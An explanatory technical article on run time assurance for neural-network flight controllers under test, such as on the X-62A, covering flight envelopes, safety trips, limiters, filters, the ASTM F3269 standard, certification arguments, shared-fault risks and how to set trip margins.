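# Envelope protection for learned flight controllers under test

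## The cleared envelope and the controller under test

Envelope protection for a learned flight controller is a separate layer of monitoring and control that keeps an aircraft within approved flight conditions while a neural network flies it. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which here turns measurements such as airspeed and pitch angle into flight commands. Its behaviour comes from training, so engineers call it a learned controller, or an agent. Engineers cannot tell from the weights what it will command in an untested situation, and testing every situation is impractical. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous control system may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. A test team therefore assumes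 that the network will at some point command something dangerous, and arranges for the aircraft to survive it. Run time assurance is the general name for using a monitor and a trusted fallback to make an unverified controller safe while it runs.

### What the aircraft can do and what the test may use

Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes, attitudes and loads in which it can fly under control and without damage. Much of the envelope's shape follows from the load factor (Nz), which is lift divided by weight, expressed in g. In steady level flight it is 1 g. In a level turn, the wings have to hold the aircraft up and also turn it, so the load factor rises to 1/cos φ at a bank angle φ, which is 2 g at 60 degrees and nearly 4 g at 75.

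The stall bounds the envelope at low speed. A wing makes more lift as it meets the air at a steeper angle (the angle of attack), up to a critical angle where the airflow separates and lift drops. Available lift also grows with the square of airspeed, so the largest load factor the wing can produce is roughly

Nz,max = (V / Vs)²

where V is the airspeed and Vs the stall speed at 1 g. An aircraft that stalls at 120 knots in level flight stalls at 240 knots in a 4 g pull. A controller can thus stall an aircraft at a comfortable-looking speed simply by commanding too much load factor. In a fighter the lost lift may be the smaller problem. Nguyen, Gilbert and Ogburn (1980), in *Control-System Techniques for Improved Departure/Spin Resistance for Fighter Aircraft*, review how motions about the different axes feed into one another at high angle of attack, and how control-system design can make a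 fighter more resistant to departure (a sudden loss of control) and to spins.

At higher speeds the wing can produce more lift than the structure or the crew can withstand. F-16 pilots turn at close to 9 g, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out at that load. Air loads limit the top speed, and thin air limits the altitude. The X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, is the main American test aircraft for learned controllers. Edwards Air Force Base's *X62A Vista* lists its maximum speed as Mach 1.2 (1.2 times the speed of sound) at sea level and more than Mach 2 at altitude, with a ceiling above 50,000 feet.

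A test uses far less than the aircraft's full flight envelope. The cleared envelope is the range of speed, altitude, attitude, load factor and other quantities in which the team has approval to fly one particular test. Its limits can be very tight. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes X-62A flights in September 2024 that held the load factor between 0.2 and 4 g in one test and kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in another.

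Such a small region leaves room for error. If the experiment is confined to the middle of the envelope, a pilot can still recover an aircraft that breaks out of the test limits. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues give this justification for the restricted envelopes of the X-62A and of a Learjet that Calspan operates for similar work.

A flight envelope on paper is a prediction until somebody has flown it, so test teams widen it in steps. The programme for the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane, skipped some of those steps. *Data-Driven Aerospace Engineering* (2020) recounts that in 2001 a review panel told the programme to extend its high-rate-of-descent testing and fly other deferred tests, so as to define and understand the high-risk part of the envelope, where the aircraft could roll off to one side. The panel also wanted the results used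 to update the operating limits and the training simulator. Simulator accuracy matters even more for a learned controller, because if the simulator is wrong about part of the envelope, the network will have been trained there on an aircraft that behaves differently from the real one.

An aircraft can be within its limits and still be certain to break one. For example, an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second on a path 20 degrees below the horizon loses about 80 metres before it levels off, even if it starts a 4 g pull at once. If it is 60 metres above the floor of its cleared envelope, it will go through the floor. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the constraints now from those in which a control law can keep satisfying them. The recoverable set for a given fallback controller contains the states from which that controller can keep the aircraft inside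 the limits. A protection layer has to act before the aircraft leaves this set.

### From training to the control surfaces

Most learned flight controllers of this kind are trained by reinforcement learning. At each time step, the network receives the state of a simulated aircraft and returns commands, and the simulator returns a new state and a numerical reward. Over thousands to millions of these steps, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to favour commands that earn more reward. Training rewards any behaviour that works in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulated aircraft responds faster or more cleanly than the real one.

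Teams approach live flight in stages. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the sequence for recent X-62A flights as software simulation, then simulation with hardware in the loop, then live flight. In I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, Hefron of DARPA reports that the ACE programme's first live flights had no major issues but showed some differences from the simulated results, which he thought normal for the transition.

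In the air, the agent typically commands a load factor, a roll rate and a throttle setting many times a second, and conventional software moves the control surfaces. This division is a design choice. The simulated aircraft in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), for instance, takes forward acceleration, pitch rate and roll rate as its commands instead.

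Singletary and colleagues describe the path on the X-62A in some detail. A load factor command enters an interface module from Lockheed Martin, which converts it into a pitch rate, the speed at which the nose should rise or fall. In their simplified model of the aircraft, with wings level and the nose near the horizon, the relation is

pitch rate = (g / V) × (Nz − 1)

so that a command of 4 g at 200 metres per second amounts to a pitch rate of about 8.4 degrees a second. Roll rate commands need no conversion and go straight on. The lower layers of the flight control system then work out how far to deflect the elevator, ailerons and rudder. In these particular flights a human pilot supplied the commands, and the system had to translate the pilot's pitch rate into a load factor first so that the protection could work on it. An agent that already commands load factor skips this step.

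A designer can insert protection at several places along this path. Between the agent and the interface, a layer can clip or alter the command while it is still a plain number in g or degrees per second. This is convenient, but a command within limits can still produce a motion outside them, because the interface may convert it wrongly or the aircraft may respond unexpectedly. A monitor on the aircraft's measured state catches such errors wherever they arise, but it reacts only once the aircraft has started to move. At the far end of the path, a monitor can check the control surfaces themselves. A hardover, a fault that quickly drives a command to its extreme and holds it there, shows up in the elevator's rate of movement before much load factor has built up. The variables that Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues list as examples for the X-62A and the Learjet include both kinds of measurement: surface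 deflections and deflection rates, as well as angle of attack, sideslip (air meeting the aircraft from the side), load factor, airspeed and roll rate.

### Trips, limiters and filters

Suppose an agent under a 4 g limit commands 7 g. A safety trip disengages the agent when the measured load factor reaches the limit, and the fallback controller takes over. A command limiter sends 4 g instead and leaves the agent engaged. A safety filter uses the aircraft's current state to compute and send the command closest to 7 g that keeps the aircraft within all its limits.

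The trip is the crudest of these and needs the least knowledge, because it only compares a measurement with a limit, without predicting how the aircraft will move next. The Air Current, a trade publication, reports that the safety trips on the X-62A monitor more than 200 limits, and that when one fires, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human.

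A limiter is almost as simple. For a load factor u that the agent requests, it sends max(0.2, min(4, u)), and Singletary and colleagues used just such a clamp in their load factor test. Their model treats the response as a first-order lag,

dNz/dt = (u − Nz) / τ

in which the load factor closes the remaining gap to the command at a rate set by the time constant τ and never runs past it. On that model a clamped command guarantees a clamped load factor. In flight the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the clamped command stayed within bounds, and the measured load factor still went over by fractions of a g, because the real response is more complicated than the model. The overshoot is small, but it matters to anyone who puts a limiter and a trip on the same aircraft. One purpose of this limiter was to avoid safety trips, and with the trip at exactly 4 g it would have failed at that.

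Clamping works for load factor because the command and the limited quantity are nearly the same. It does nothing for altitude. A 4 g pull takes the aircraft up from level flight but towards the ground when the aircraft is upside down, and a load factor limiter allows both. A filter can distinguish the two because it uses the aircraft's attitude, speed and height to predict where the command leads. Its guarantees therefore depend on how accurately it models the aircraft.

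After a trip, the fallback controller, a trusted control law or manoeuvre, takes over. On the X-62A and the Learjet, the fallback is a human pilot flying the aircraft with its ordinary flying qualities. Some filters also contain their own fallback. The filter that Singletary and colleagues flew used a level 180-degree turn, which leads away from a forbidden boundary without changing height.

The safety pilot is a human, on board or at a ground station, who can take control from the system under test. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues describe the job for a hypothetical test, "Have Leash", in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a leader. The safety pilot flies the aircraft to the test range and between test points, keeps track of the surroundings, and stays ready to take over. The pilot also judges conditions that no trip covers, such as losing sight of the leader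 or lingering in its jet wash. In Have Leash, a filter prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft in its airspace, the trips protect the envelope, and the safety pilot backs up the filter. The designers have to keep the filter's manoeuvres within the trip limits, or avoiding a collision could disengage the system.

### The protection that production aircraft already have

Many aircraft in ordinary service also have envelope protection, and the shared name can cause confusion. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers process the pilot's stick inputs and move the control surfaces, so the manufacturer can write limits into the control law. The F-16's angle-of-attack limiter is one example. A speaker in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *The Safety Value of Protected Flight Controls* (2022) recalls that General Dynamics made more than 200 wind-tunnel entries to get the shape of the wing's leading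 edge right, and then had to decide where to set the limiter.

Production envelope protection guards against the pilot's inputs. Its designers know the control law thoroughly because they wrote it, and they want to give the pilot as much of the full envelope as is safe. The protection around an agent under test guards against the controller itself, which the team understands much less well, and it holds the aircraft to a smaller region that may change between tests. Kohler (2026), in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested safety rules in April 2026 that keep autonomous vehicles within limits the user sets. An agent flying through an F-16's flight control computer may be subject to both kinds of protection, but the production limiter acts near the edge of the full envelope, so it can't keep a test below 4 g.

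### Nuisance trips and missed trips

A protection layer can fail in two ways. A nuisance trip disengages the controller under test when the aircraft would have stayed safe anyway. A missed trip occurs when the layer does not disengage the controller, or does so too late for the fallback controller to keep the aircraft inside its limits.

A missed trip can destroy the aircraft and kill the people in it, so teams set their limits cautiously. A nuisance trip interrupts a manoeuvre and wastes some fuel, but it can also keep the mission from achieving its goals, which Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues list as an accident, alongside injury and the loss of the aircraft. They point out that a failed test wastes money and data and also requires another flight, which exposes the pilots to risk again. Singletary and colleagues add that conservative trips may be overly restrictive for systems that have to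 perform near the edge of their envelope. A test team has most to learn about an agent in those conditions, and if the trip fires early every time, the team gets no record of how the agent behaves there.

Nuisance trips are also hard to count. Once a trip has disengaged it, nobody can see what the agent would have done in the next two seconds. The team can replay the moment in simulation, but then they are judging the trip with the same kind of model that made the agent's behaviour uncertain.

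## Why the protection sits outside the controller

A team that wants a learned controller to respect a 4 g limit could teach it the limit in training and fly it without a separate protection layer. Teams do use training in this way, but they don't rely on it to keep the aircraft safe. The argument for an outside layer has three premises:

1. Engineers cannot verify what the network will command in every situation it may meet.
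2. Engineers can verify a small monitor and a simple fallback controller.
3. The monitor and the fallback controller alone decide which commands reach the aircraft.

If all three hold, the aircraft stays safe whatever the network commands. The team can then retrain or replace the network without showing again that the aircraft is safe.

### Why testing the network is not enough

Commercial aviation's strictest safety target is about one failure in a billion flight hours, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, a team that flies T hours without one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/T. Demonstrating one failure in a billion hours would therefore take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. An experimental aircraft with a safety pilot doesn't have to meet an airline's target, but even one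 failure in 100,000 hours would take 300,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate. Retraining produces a different controller, so the count would start again.

The earlier estimate of hundreds of billions of test hours is at best a loose guide for aircraft. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) also uses it, citing a study of how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability.

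Mathematical proof is an alternative to testing. A trained network is a fixed formula, and software tools can sometimes prove that its output stays within a range for every input in some region. Rowanhill and colleagues report that the effort grows in proportion to problem size on many benchmarks, but exponentially in the worst case. They think direct proof may one day be practical for many neural network controllers, but that fielding one sooner requires another approach. For flight, the proof also has to cover how the network and aircraft behave together over time, not just the network's output, because the effect of a command depends on the aircraft's attitude.

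### What the monitor and the fallback have to guarantee

The monitor and fallback need a much simpler proof. Let S be the fallback controller's recoverable set. At each time step the monitor takes the current state x and the agent's command u, and predicts the next state F(x, u). The layer then sends

- u, if F(x, u) is in S
- the fallback controller's command, otherwise.

Suppose the aircraft starts in S. If the layer passes on the agent's command, the next state is in S because the monitor has just checked that. If the layer sends the fallback command, the next state is in S because the fallback controller can continue the same recovery from there. The aircraft is therefore in S after one step and, by repeating the argument, after every later step. The proof works for any u, however the network arrived at it. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out, the proof gets no harder as the main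 controller grows more complex, and it doesn't depend on how well that controller performs its task.

The check itself can be short. For an aircraft diving towards the floor of its cleared envelope, with a wings-level pull-up as the fallback, a rough condition for staying in S is

height above floor > V² (1 − cos γ) / (g (Nz − 1))

where V is the speed, γ the angle of the dive and Nz the load factor of the pull-up. For the earlier example of a 20-degree descent at 200 metres per second, it gives the 80 metres already mentioned. An engineer can work through this formula for every speed and dive angle in the cleared envelope, which nobody can do for the network that commanded the dive.

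Engineers disagree about how much they have to prove about the fallback controller. One school, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe it, verifies the fallback thoroughly in advance. Another allows an unverified fallback if the monitor simulates each recovery before relying on it. The system keeps the latest recovery that passed this check and flies it if the fallback controller fails to find a new one. Even a neural network could propose the recoveries, though engineers would then have to verify the check and the aircraft model it uses.

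### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

This arrangement became known in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it for industrial computing systems, and a 1998 paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented it as a way to upgrade control software safely while the system keeps running. Retraining a flight agent between sorties raises much the same problem.

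In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace how the idea moved into aviation. In 2001 Sha discussed it in an aerospace context, using a simple, well-verified control subsystem to protect a complex, high-performance one. Clark and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory called this run time assurance in 2013. In 2015 Schierman and colleagues extended it to flight systems with multiple fallbacks and protection at several levels, from the inner control loop to mission planning for a whole fleet.

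The standards organisation ASTM International published F3269 in 2017, a standard practice for bounding the behaviour of uncrewed aircraft that contain functions too complex to certify in the usual way. It published a second edition in 2021. Nagarajan and colleagues, who include the chair of the group that revised the standard, describe a draft of the second edition.

Its block diagram has one untrusted box, the complex function, among several trusted ones. Sensor data enter through an input manager, which checks that they are valid and consistent before the trusted boxes use them. The complex function and one or more recovery functions each produce commands, and all of these lines run to a switch. A single line leaves the switch for the aircraft. The safety monitor sits to one side, watches the aircraft's behaviour, and tells the switch which source to connect. In a variant of the design,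 it also watches the complex function's output directly. The parts correspond roughly to those of the X-62A:

| Part in F3269 | What it does | Counterpart on the X-62A |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Computes commands without certification-grade evidence behind it | The learned agent |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour | The safety trips |
| Trigger threshold | Marks the value at which the monitor acts | The limit set for each trip |
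| Switch | Connects one source of commands to the aircraft | The mechanism that disengages the agent |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Automatic stabilisation, then the pilot |

For the design in this diagram, the draft requires every operating point of the complex function to have a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer has to develop one or forbid operation. If a team has shown that its pull-up works above 250 knots but not below, the agent may not fly below 250 knots, even if it would fly well there.

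The trusted parts must also meet the assurance level required for the complex function's job. If an error in that job could destroy the aircraft, the monitor, switch and recovery function need evidence at the strictest level. The recovery function may perform worse than the agent, but it has to work safely everywhere the agent operates. The standard therefore moves the work of verification from a network, where it may be impossible, to parts that engineers have a chance of verifying.

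Adding monitors also creates more possible conflicts between them. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at once, and the two recoveries may require different maneuvers. The draft requires the monitor to give the switch one unambiguous choice, but leaves the method to the designer. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe a NASA architecture that handles the most critical threat first, as a pilot would, and accepts that the aircraft may cross the other boundary meanwhile. The X-62A largely avoids the problem despite its 200 or so limits, because tripping any of them triggers the same fallback.

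The fallback can vary widely, as the examples in the standard's appendices show. Kannan describes an experimental aircraft that has flown for two decades with an adaptive neural network controller and a human safety pilot as the recovery function. The German cargo drone project ALAADy uses run time assurance to enforce a geofence, a boundary defined by coordinates. If the drone crosses the boundary, the system ends the flight before it can reach a populated area. Because nobody is on board, the system can sacrifice the drone to protect people on the ground.

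### What certification authorities accept

Civil aviation authorities traditionally require design-time assurance, evidence of how the manufacturer specified, built and tested each piece of hardware and software. Neural networks fit this process badly, as do commercial components whose source code or engineering records are unavailable. Nagarajan and colleagues present F3269 as an alternative way to meet the safety requirements for such parts. One stated goal of the revision is to let manufacturers upgrade the untrusted function after certification while changing the certification as little as possible.

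Mike Vukas of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contributed an example to this work in which a machine-learning autopilot keeps learning in flight. Run time assurance limits what the autopilot can do, and as a second layer of protection, the pilot can disengage it or take the yoke. The FAA and NASA also sought research in this area. In response, *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) compared run time assurance with development assurance for a hypothetical electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, in which simple software could take over from highly automated flight and propulsion control.

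The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a "specific" category for drones, in which the requirements depend on the risk of the operation. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that a monitor can reduce this risk by enforcing limits on altitude, speed or area. An applicant can use these arguments to make a case to an authority, but none of them amounts to general approval of learned controllers. Under F3269, the applicant must still work with the authority to define the system that the assurance covers.

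For US military aircraft, the airworthiness criteria are in a handbook called MIL-HDBK-516C. Rowanhill and colleagues examined how a neural network with a safety filter would fare against them. They describe the handbook's implicit reasoning as

verified controller + verified vehicle → safe aircraft

and the reasoning with a filter as

simpler controller properties + verified filter + simpler vehicle properties → safe aircraft.

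The controller still appears in the second line. Engineers have less to prove about it, but they haven't removed it from the argument.

In sections 14 and 15 of the handbook, on system safety and on computer systems and software, the researchers identified two criteria that a complex network could not practically meet by the usual methods. Criterion 15.2.3 calls for a plan to verify all the functions of the control system. The researchers judged that the filter's mathematical guarantees can fully support this, because the function to verify becomes "keep the aircraft within these constraints". Criterion 14.3.3 calls for an evaluation of the software to eliminate hazardous events. The filter helps only with hazards that its constraints rule out. If it guards only altitude and load factor, for instance, the network could still run the aircraft out of fuel.

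Rowanhill and colleagues built the case as a structured argument, a tree of claims with evidence at the ends of the branches. It needs 51 pieces of evidence, including proofs, simulation results, expert reviews and tests of the models. They ran out of time to analyse other important sections, including sections 4 and 6, which cover systems and control behaviour. They therefore argue that a filter can help with two difficult criteria, which is far from showing that an aircraft flown by a neural network would pass the whole handbook.

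### Faults that the monitor and the controller share

The safety case assumes that the monitor still works when the agent goes wrong. A common-cause failure, which is a single fault that disables two parts meant to fail independently, would break that assumption. Putting the protection in a separate box does not prevent such a failure if both boxes depend on the same thing.

Suppose the load factor sensor sticks at 1 g, and both the agent and the monitor read it. The agent's target is 3 g, so it commands a harder pull. The monitor also reads 1 g and does not trip, so the load factor can rise past the limit even though the monitor's software contains no error. False sensor data have caused accidents in production aircraft too.

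A shared computer creates a similar risk. If the agent's software takes too much processor time or corrupts the monitor's memory, the monitor may act late or not at all. A fault on a shared data bus, which carries measurements between computers, can leave both programs using old values. Nagarajan and colleagues require designers to protect the monitor from corruption by untrusted data. The working group was still debating whether the input manager should check the complex function's output before it reached the monitor and switch.

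Some of these faults are easy to catch. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe "heartbeat" signals, whose absence shows that a component has stopped, and reasonableness checks, which reject values outside a plausible range. A heartbeat would expose a dead computer, but neither check would catch the stuck sensor, because 1 g is a plausible load factor. To catch that fault, the designer needs a second, independent measurement for comparison. A failure in the navigation data can also make the recovery dangerous. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give the example of an automatic ground-avoidance system that rolls the aircraft upside down and pulls towards the ground because its attitude data is wrong. The protection layer therefore has to monitor its own health as well as the agent's behaviour.

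A wrong model of the aircraft is harder to catch, because every component may be working as designed. The formula for the dive assumed that the aircraft reaches 4 g at once. If the load factor takes a full second to build and the aircraft keeps descending at its original angle in the meantime, it loses another 68 metres. The recovery then needs about 150 metres, and a monitor that uses the formula acts too late. If the team trained the agent in a simulator with the same mistake, the agent will also tend to pull up too late, so the two errors occur together. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. Designers can allow for a range of deviations, but they then have to keep the aircraft further from its limits, which restricts the agent more.

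### When the monitor is hard to verify too

A trip that compares one measurement with one number is easy to verify. Calculating that number is much harder, because the recoverable set depends on speed, attitude, altitude and everything else that affects the recovery. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain that engineers can compute a safe set in advance for simple systems, but that the methods generally don't scale to complex ones and may produce sets much smaller than necessary. Engineers can instead simulate the recovery on board during flight. This is more practical for a complicated aircraft, but the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise the further ahead it reaches. The simulation also checks the path only at separate points, so it does not strictly prove that the aircraft stays within its limits between them.

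Filters add an optimisation problem that the computer has to solve on time at every step. Rowanhill and colleagues concede that engineers cannot fully verify the safety of a complex filter, or of a complex network, by direct testing, so they rely on the theory behind the filter. This weakens the claim that the protection is simple, but engineers can still review each step of the filter because they wrote it from explicit equations and can state what it has to guarantee. They have no comparable derivation for a trained network's weights.

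### How much confidence the network still needs

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues caution that run time assurance should add to confidence in safety, and does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller. Part of the reason is that, as they note, a protection layer adds complexity, more components that can fail, more certification evidence to collect and, where cyber security matters, more places to attack. They advise against run time assurance when a simple controller would do the job or engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. It suits systems where safety matters, only a complex controller can do the job, and nobody can certify that controller by conventional means.

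Some simple arithmetic gives another reason. If the protection works imperfectly, then

rate of accidents = rate of dangerous commands × chance that the protection fails when needed.

Suppose the protection fails once in 10,000 times. A controller that issues a dangerous command every 100 hours will then cause an accident about once in a million hours. With the same protection, a controller that issues one every minute will cause an accident about every 170 hours. These figures assume that dangerous commands and protection failures are independent. If they share a cause, accidents will be more frequent, because dangerous commands will be more likely to come when the protection has failed.

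Safety is independent of the network only if the monitor is ideal and its model is accurate. With a real monitor, the network's behaviour still affects the risk, so a team that retrains the network should check whether the new version needs protection more often. The team can do this by counting interventions in simulation, which is much easier than proving that the network never makes a mistake.

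### Training the agent to respect the limits

Training can reduce the number of dangerous commands. The designer can subtract reward whenever the simulated aircraft breaks a limit, or switch on the protection during training so that the agent never breaks one. With the penalty, the agent still experiences its mistakes. Training with the protection on is safer on real hardware, but the agent may learn to rely on the protection layer, because it loses no reward for approaching too fast if a filter always brakes in time.

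Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to investigate this. An ablation study removes or changes one component of a system at a time to measure its effect. The researchers compared five ways of training:

- no protection and no penalty
- no protection, with a penalty for breaking a limit
- protection without a penalty
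- protection, with a penalty each time it intervened
- protection, with the training algorithm recording the corrected command as if the agent had issued it.

Each experiment was repeated from ten random starting points, and every trained agent was tested 100 times, with the protection on and with it off. An agent counted as dependent on the protection if its performance dropped significantly without it.

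Some agents became dependent on the protection in experiments where they had to dock a simulated spacecraft in two dimensions. Agents trained under protection with no penalty for interventions succeeded in 92% of runs with the protection on and 34% with it off. Agents trained with the penalty succeeded in 73% and 46%, respectively. In the three-dimensional version, agents trained with the penalty succeeded in about 90% of runs whether the protection was on or off. Results also varied between agents that differed only in their random starting point, so a team that trains one independent agent cannot assume the next will be independent too.

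Agents can have a high success rate and still rely on the protection to stay within limits. In another set of two-dimensional docking experiments, with a different kind of protection, agents trained without a penalty docked in 85% of runs with protection and 83% without it. But the protection intervened on average in 242 of the 349 time steps in a run, and when it was off, the agents broke the limits in 155 of 230 steps. Agents trained with a penalty needed about one intervention per run and docked slightly more often.

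Across all the experiments, agents trained without protection but penalized for violations were consistently among the best performers when tested with the protection off. Where training itself has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend training with protection and penalizing the agent each time the protection intervenes. Recording the corrected command as the agent's own worked badly in most experiments that used PPO, one of the study's two training algorithms. In a pendulum-balancing task, PPO agents trained this way lasted all 200 time steps with the protection on, but only about 65 on average without it.

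*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports more favourable results for training under protection. Its agents choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, so that they communicate less often. When the researchers removed the protection and its penalty, the average interval between updates on a quadrotor fell from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds, and control became less accurate. The interval also fell on a pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart. Because the researchers removed the protection and the penalty together, the comparison cannot separate their effects. The paper also lists as an advantage that the agent can use the protection once deployed, but this helps only while the protection works.

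Hamilton and colleagues tested their agents on the pendulum and the two versions of spacecraft docking, but not on an aircraft. The 12-kilogram spacecraft starts at rest and follows linear equations of motion, whereas an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air to avoid a limit, and its response changes with speed and angle of attack. The agents also received the exact state of the system, and Hamilton and colleagues leave sensor noise and transfer to real robots for later work. Their percentages therefore don't predict how often flight agents will become dependent on the protection. But the dependence arises because protection hides the consequences of a bad command, and that could happen in any simulator.

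A team can check before flight whether an agent depends on its protection by running it in simulation with the protection off and counting violations as well as successes. This check matters especially if the aircraft and the simulator have different protection. If an agent trained with a filter and then flies with safety trips, the fallback may take over at each point where the filter used to correct the agent.

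## Where to set a trip, and what needless trips cost

An aircraft can overshoot a safety trip value because the monitor takes time to detect that the value has been passed, the switch takes time to disengage the agent, and the fallback controller takes time to change the aircraft's motion. Suppose an agent pulls so hard that the load factor rises by 4 g a second, and the fallback starts to reduce it a fifth of a second after it passes the trip value. With the trip at 4 g, the load factor reaches at least 4.8 g, even though every part of the protection has worked as designed. To keep it from exceeding 4 g, the team would have to set the trip at 3.2 g or lower. Engineers measured an overshoot in load factor on NASA's NF-15B, a modified F-15 that flew with a neural network.

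A fixed gap between trip and limit may be good enough for load factor, because engineers know roughly how fast it can rise. Altitude is harder, because the gap it needs depends on how steeply the aircraft is descending.

### An altitude floor

The earlier formula for a pull-up comes from the arc that the aircraft flies, whose radius is V²/(g(n − 1)) at load factor n. From a dive angle γ, the aircraft also descends at V sin γ during the delay before the pull-up, so in total

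height lost ≈ V sin γ × delay + V² (1 − cos γ) / (g (n − 1))

At 200 metres per second, with a 4 g pull-up and a delay of one second, the radius is about 1,360 metres. The losses, each rounded to the nearest metre, are:

| Dive angle | Lost during the delay | Lost in the pull-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 17 m | 5 m | 23 m |
| 20° | 68 m | 82 m | 150 m |
| 30° | 100 m | 182 m | 282 m |
| 45° | 141 m | 398 m | 540 m |

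In a shallow dive, most of the height loss comes from the delay, so a faster monitor helps a lot. In a steep dive, most of it comes from the pull-up itself.

The formula slightly overstates the height lost in the pull-up, because gravity acts less directly against the turn when the nose is down. At 45 degrees it gives 398 metres, while a more exact calculation gives 380. But it assumes that the aircraft holds its speed and starts with its wings level. An aircraft banked at 90 degrees that rolls at 90 degrees a second needs another second to level its wings, and in the steepest of these dives it loses another 141 metres in that time.

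The simplest trip fires at a fixed height above the floor, which has to be 540 metres to cover a 45-degree dive. Singletary and colleagues flew their altitude test in a band about 1,220 metres deep, and a fixed trip would make the bottom 44% of such a band unusable. It would also disengage an agent descending at 5 degrees that needed only 23 metres to level off.

A trip that depends on the state uses the current speed and dive angle to calculate the height needed to pull up, and fires when the aircraft has only that much height left. It lets the shallow descent continue and still catches the steep dive in time, but the team has to trust two more measurements and a model of the pull-up. A team that wants to keep the fixed trip could instead add a second trip to limit the dive angle. If the agent can never dive more steeply than 20 degrees, a height margin of 150 metres is enough, but the dive-angle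 trip needs its own margin.

The margin at the top of the band must be larger, because an aircraft that may not go below 0.2 g has only 0.8 g available to bend its path downwards, compared with 3 g in the pull-up. Under the same assumptions, levelling off from a 20-degree climb would take more than 370 metres, over twice the height needed to recover from a 20-degree dive.

### Who is flying during the delay

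The states from which the pull-up just grazes the floor form the edge of the recoverable set. A trip has to fire early enough that the aircraft is still in this set when the fallback controller takes over. In the formula, the dive angle stays constant until then, but the agent is still flying and can change it. An agent that pushes the nose down at 0.2 g during the one-second delay steepens a 20-degree dive to about 22 degrees, and the aircraft then needs about 170 metres to recover instead of 150. The safe rule is therefore to trip as soon as some command the agent could send during the delay would take the aircraft out of the recoverable set.

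Checking this rule means predicting every state the aircraft might reach. Engineers call this reachability analysis, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as a concrete basis for deciding when to switch, provided that the computer can finish the analysis in time. Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, tested a version on hardware. Their spacecraft simulator rotates freely and has to keep one axis pointing within a set angle of a target direction. At every control step, the protection layer

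1. predicts a box that contains every state the spacecraft could reach in a short time under the requested command, for any disturbance within set bounds
2. predicts further boxes that contain every state it could then reach under the fallback controller
3. passes on the requested command only if all the boxes along the recovery respect the pointing limit, and the last one lies inside a small region where the fallback controller provably keeps the spacecraft safe.

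In the experiment, a human with a joystick sent potentially unsafe commands, and the layer overrode them when necessary. It needed about a millisecond per step, in a control loop that ran about ten times a second. The test shows that the method can run in real time, but the system had only five state variables. The guarantee depends on the disturbance bounds. Wider bounds make the boxes larger, so the layer intervenes earlier and more often. Abate and colleagues also assumed that the joystick command would stay constant during the short prediction. An agent whose commands change many times a second may break that assumption.

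A margin that assumes a one-second delay is too small if the delay is actually two seconds, so the delay needs its own requirement. ASTM's F3269 standard (2021) includes an example of a timing and latency requirement in its appendices.

### A pilot as the fallback

If a human has to recover the aircraft, the delay includes the human's reaction time. *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance for Small Aircraft* (Skoog and Hook, 2019) examines this problem for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The aim was to let owners of small aircraft fit cheap, uncertified autopilots. A certified monitor would watch the autopilot and return control to the pilot before the aircraft was in danger.

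In one of the report's two case studies, the University of Tulsa modelled an aircraft that can only roll. Its roll acceleration, in degrees per second squared, is

u − 2p

where p is the roll rate and u is the control input, between −90 and 90. The term −2p is damping, the air's resistance to rolling. The aircraft may not bank beyond 90 degrees. The researchers derived the edge of the recoverable set for three kinds of pilot: one who applies full opposite control at once, one who does so after half a second, and one who does nothing.

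For an aircraft that is rolling towards the limit at 40 degrees a second, their model gives the latest bank angle at which the monitor can disconnect the autopilot:

| Pilot's response | Latest safe bank angle |
|---|---|
| Full opposite control at once | 84° |
| Full opposite control after 0.5 seconds | 76° |
| None | 70° |

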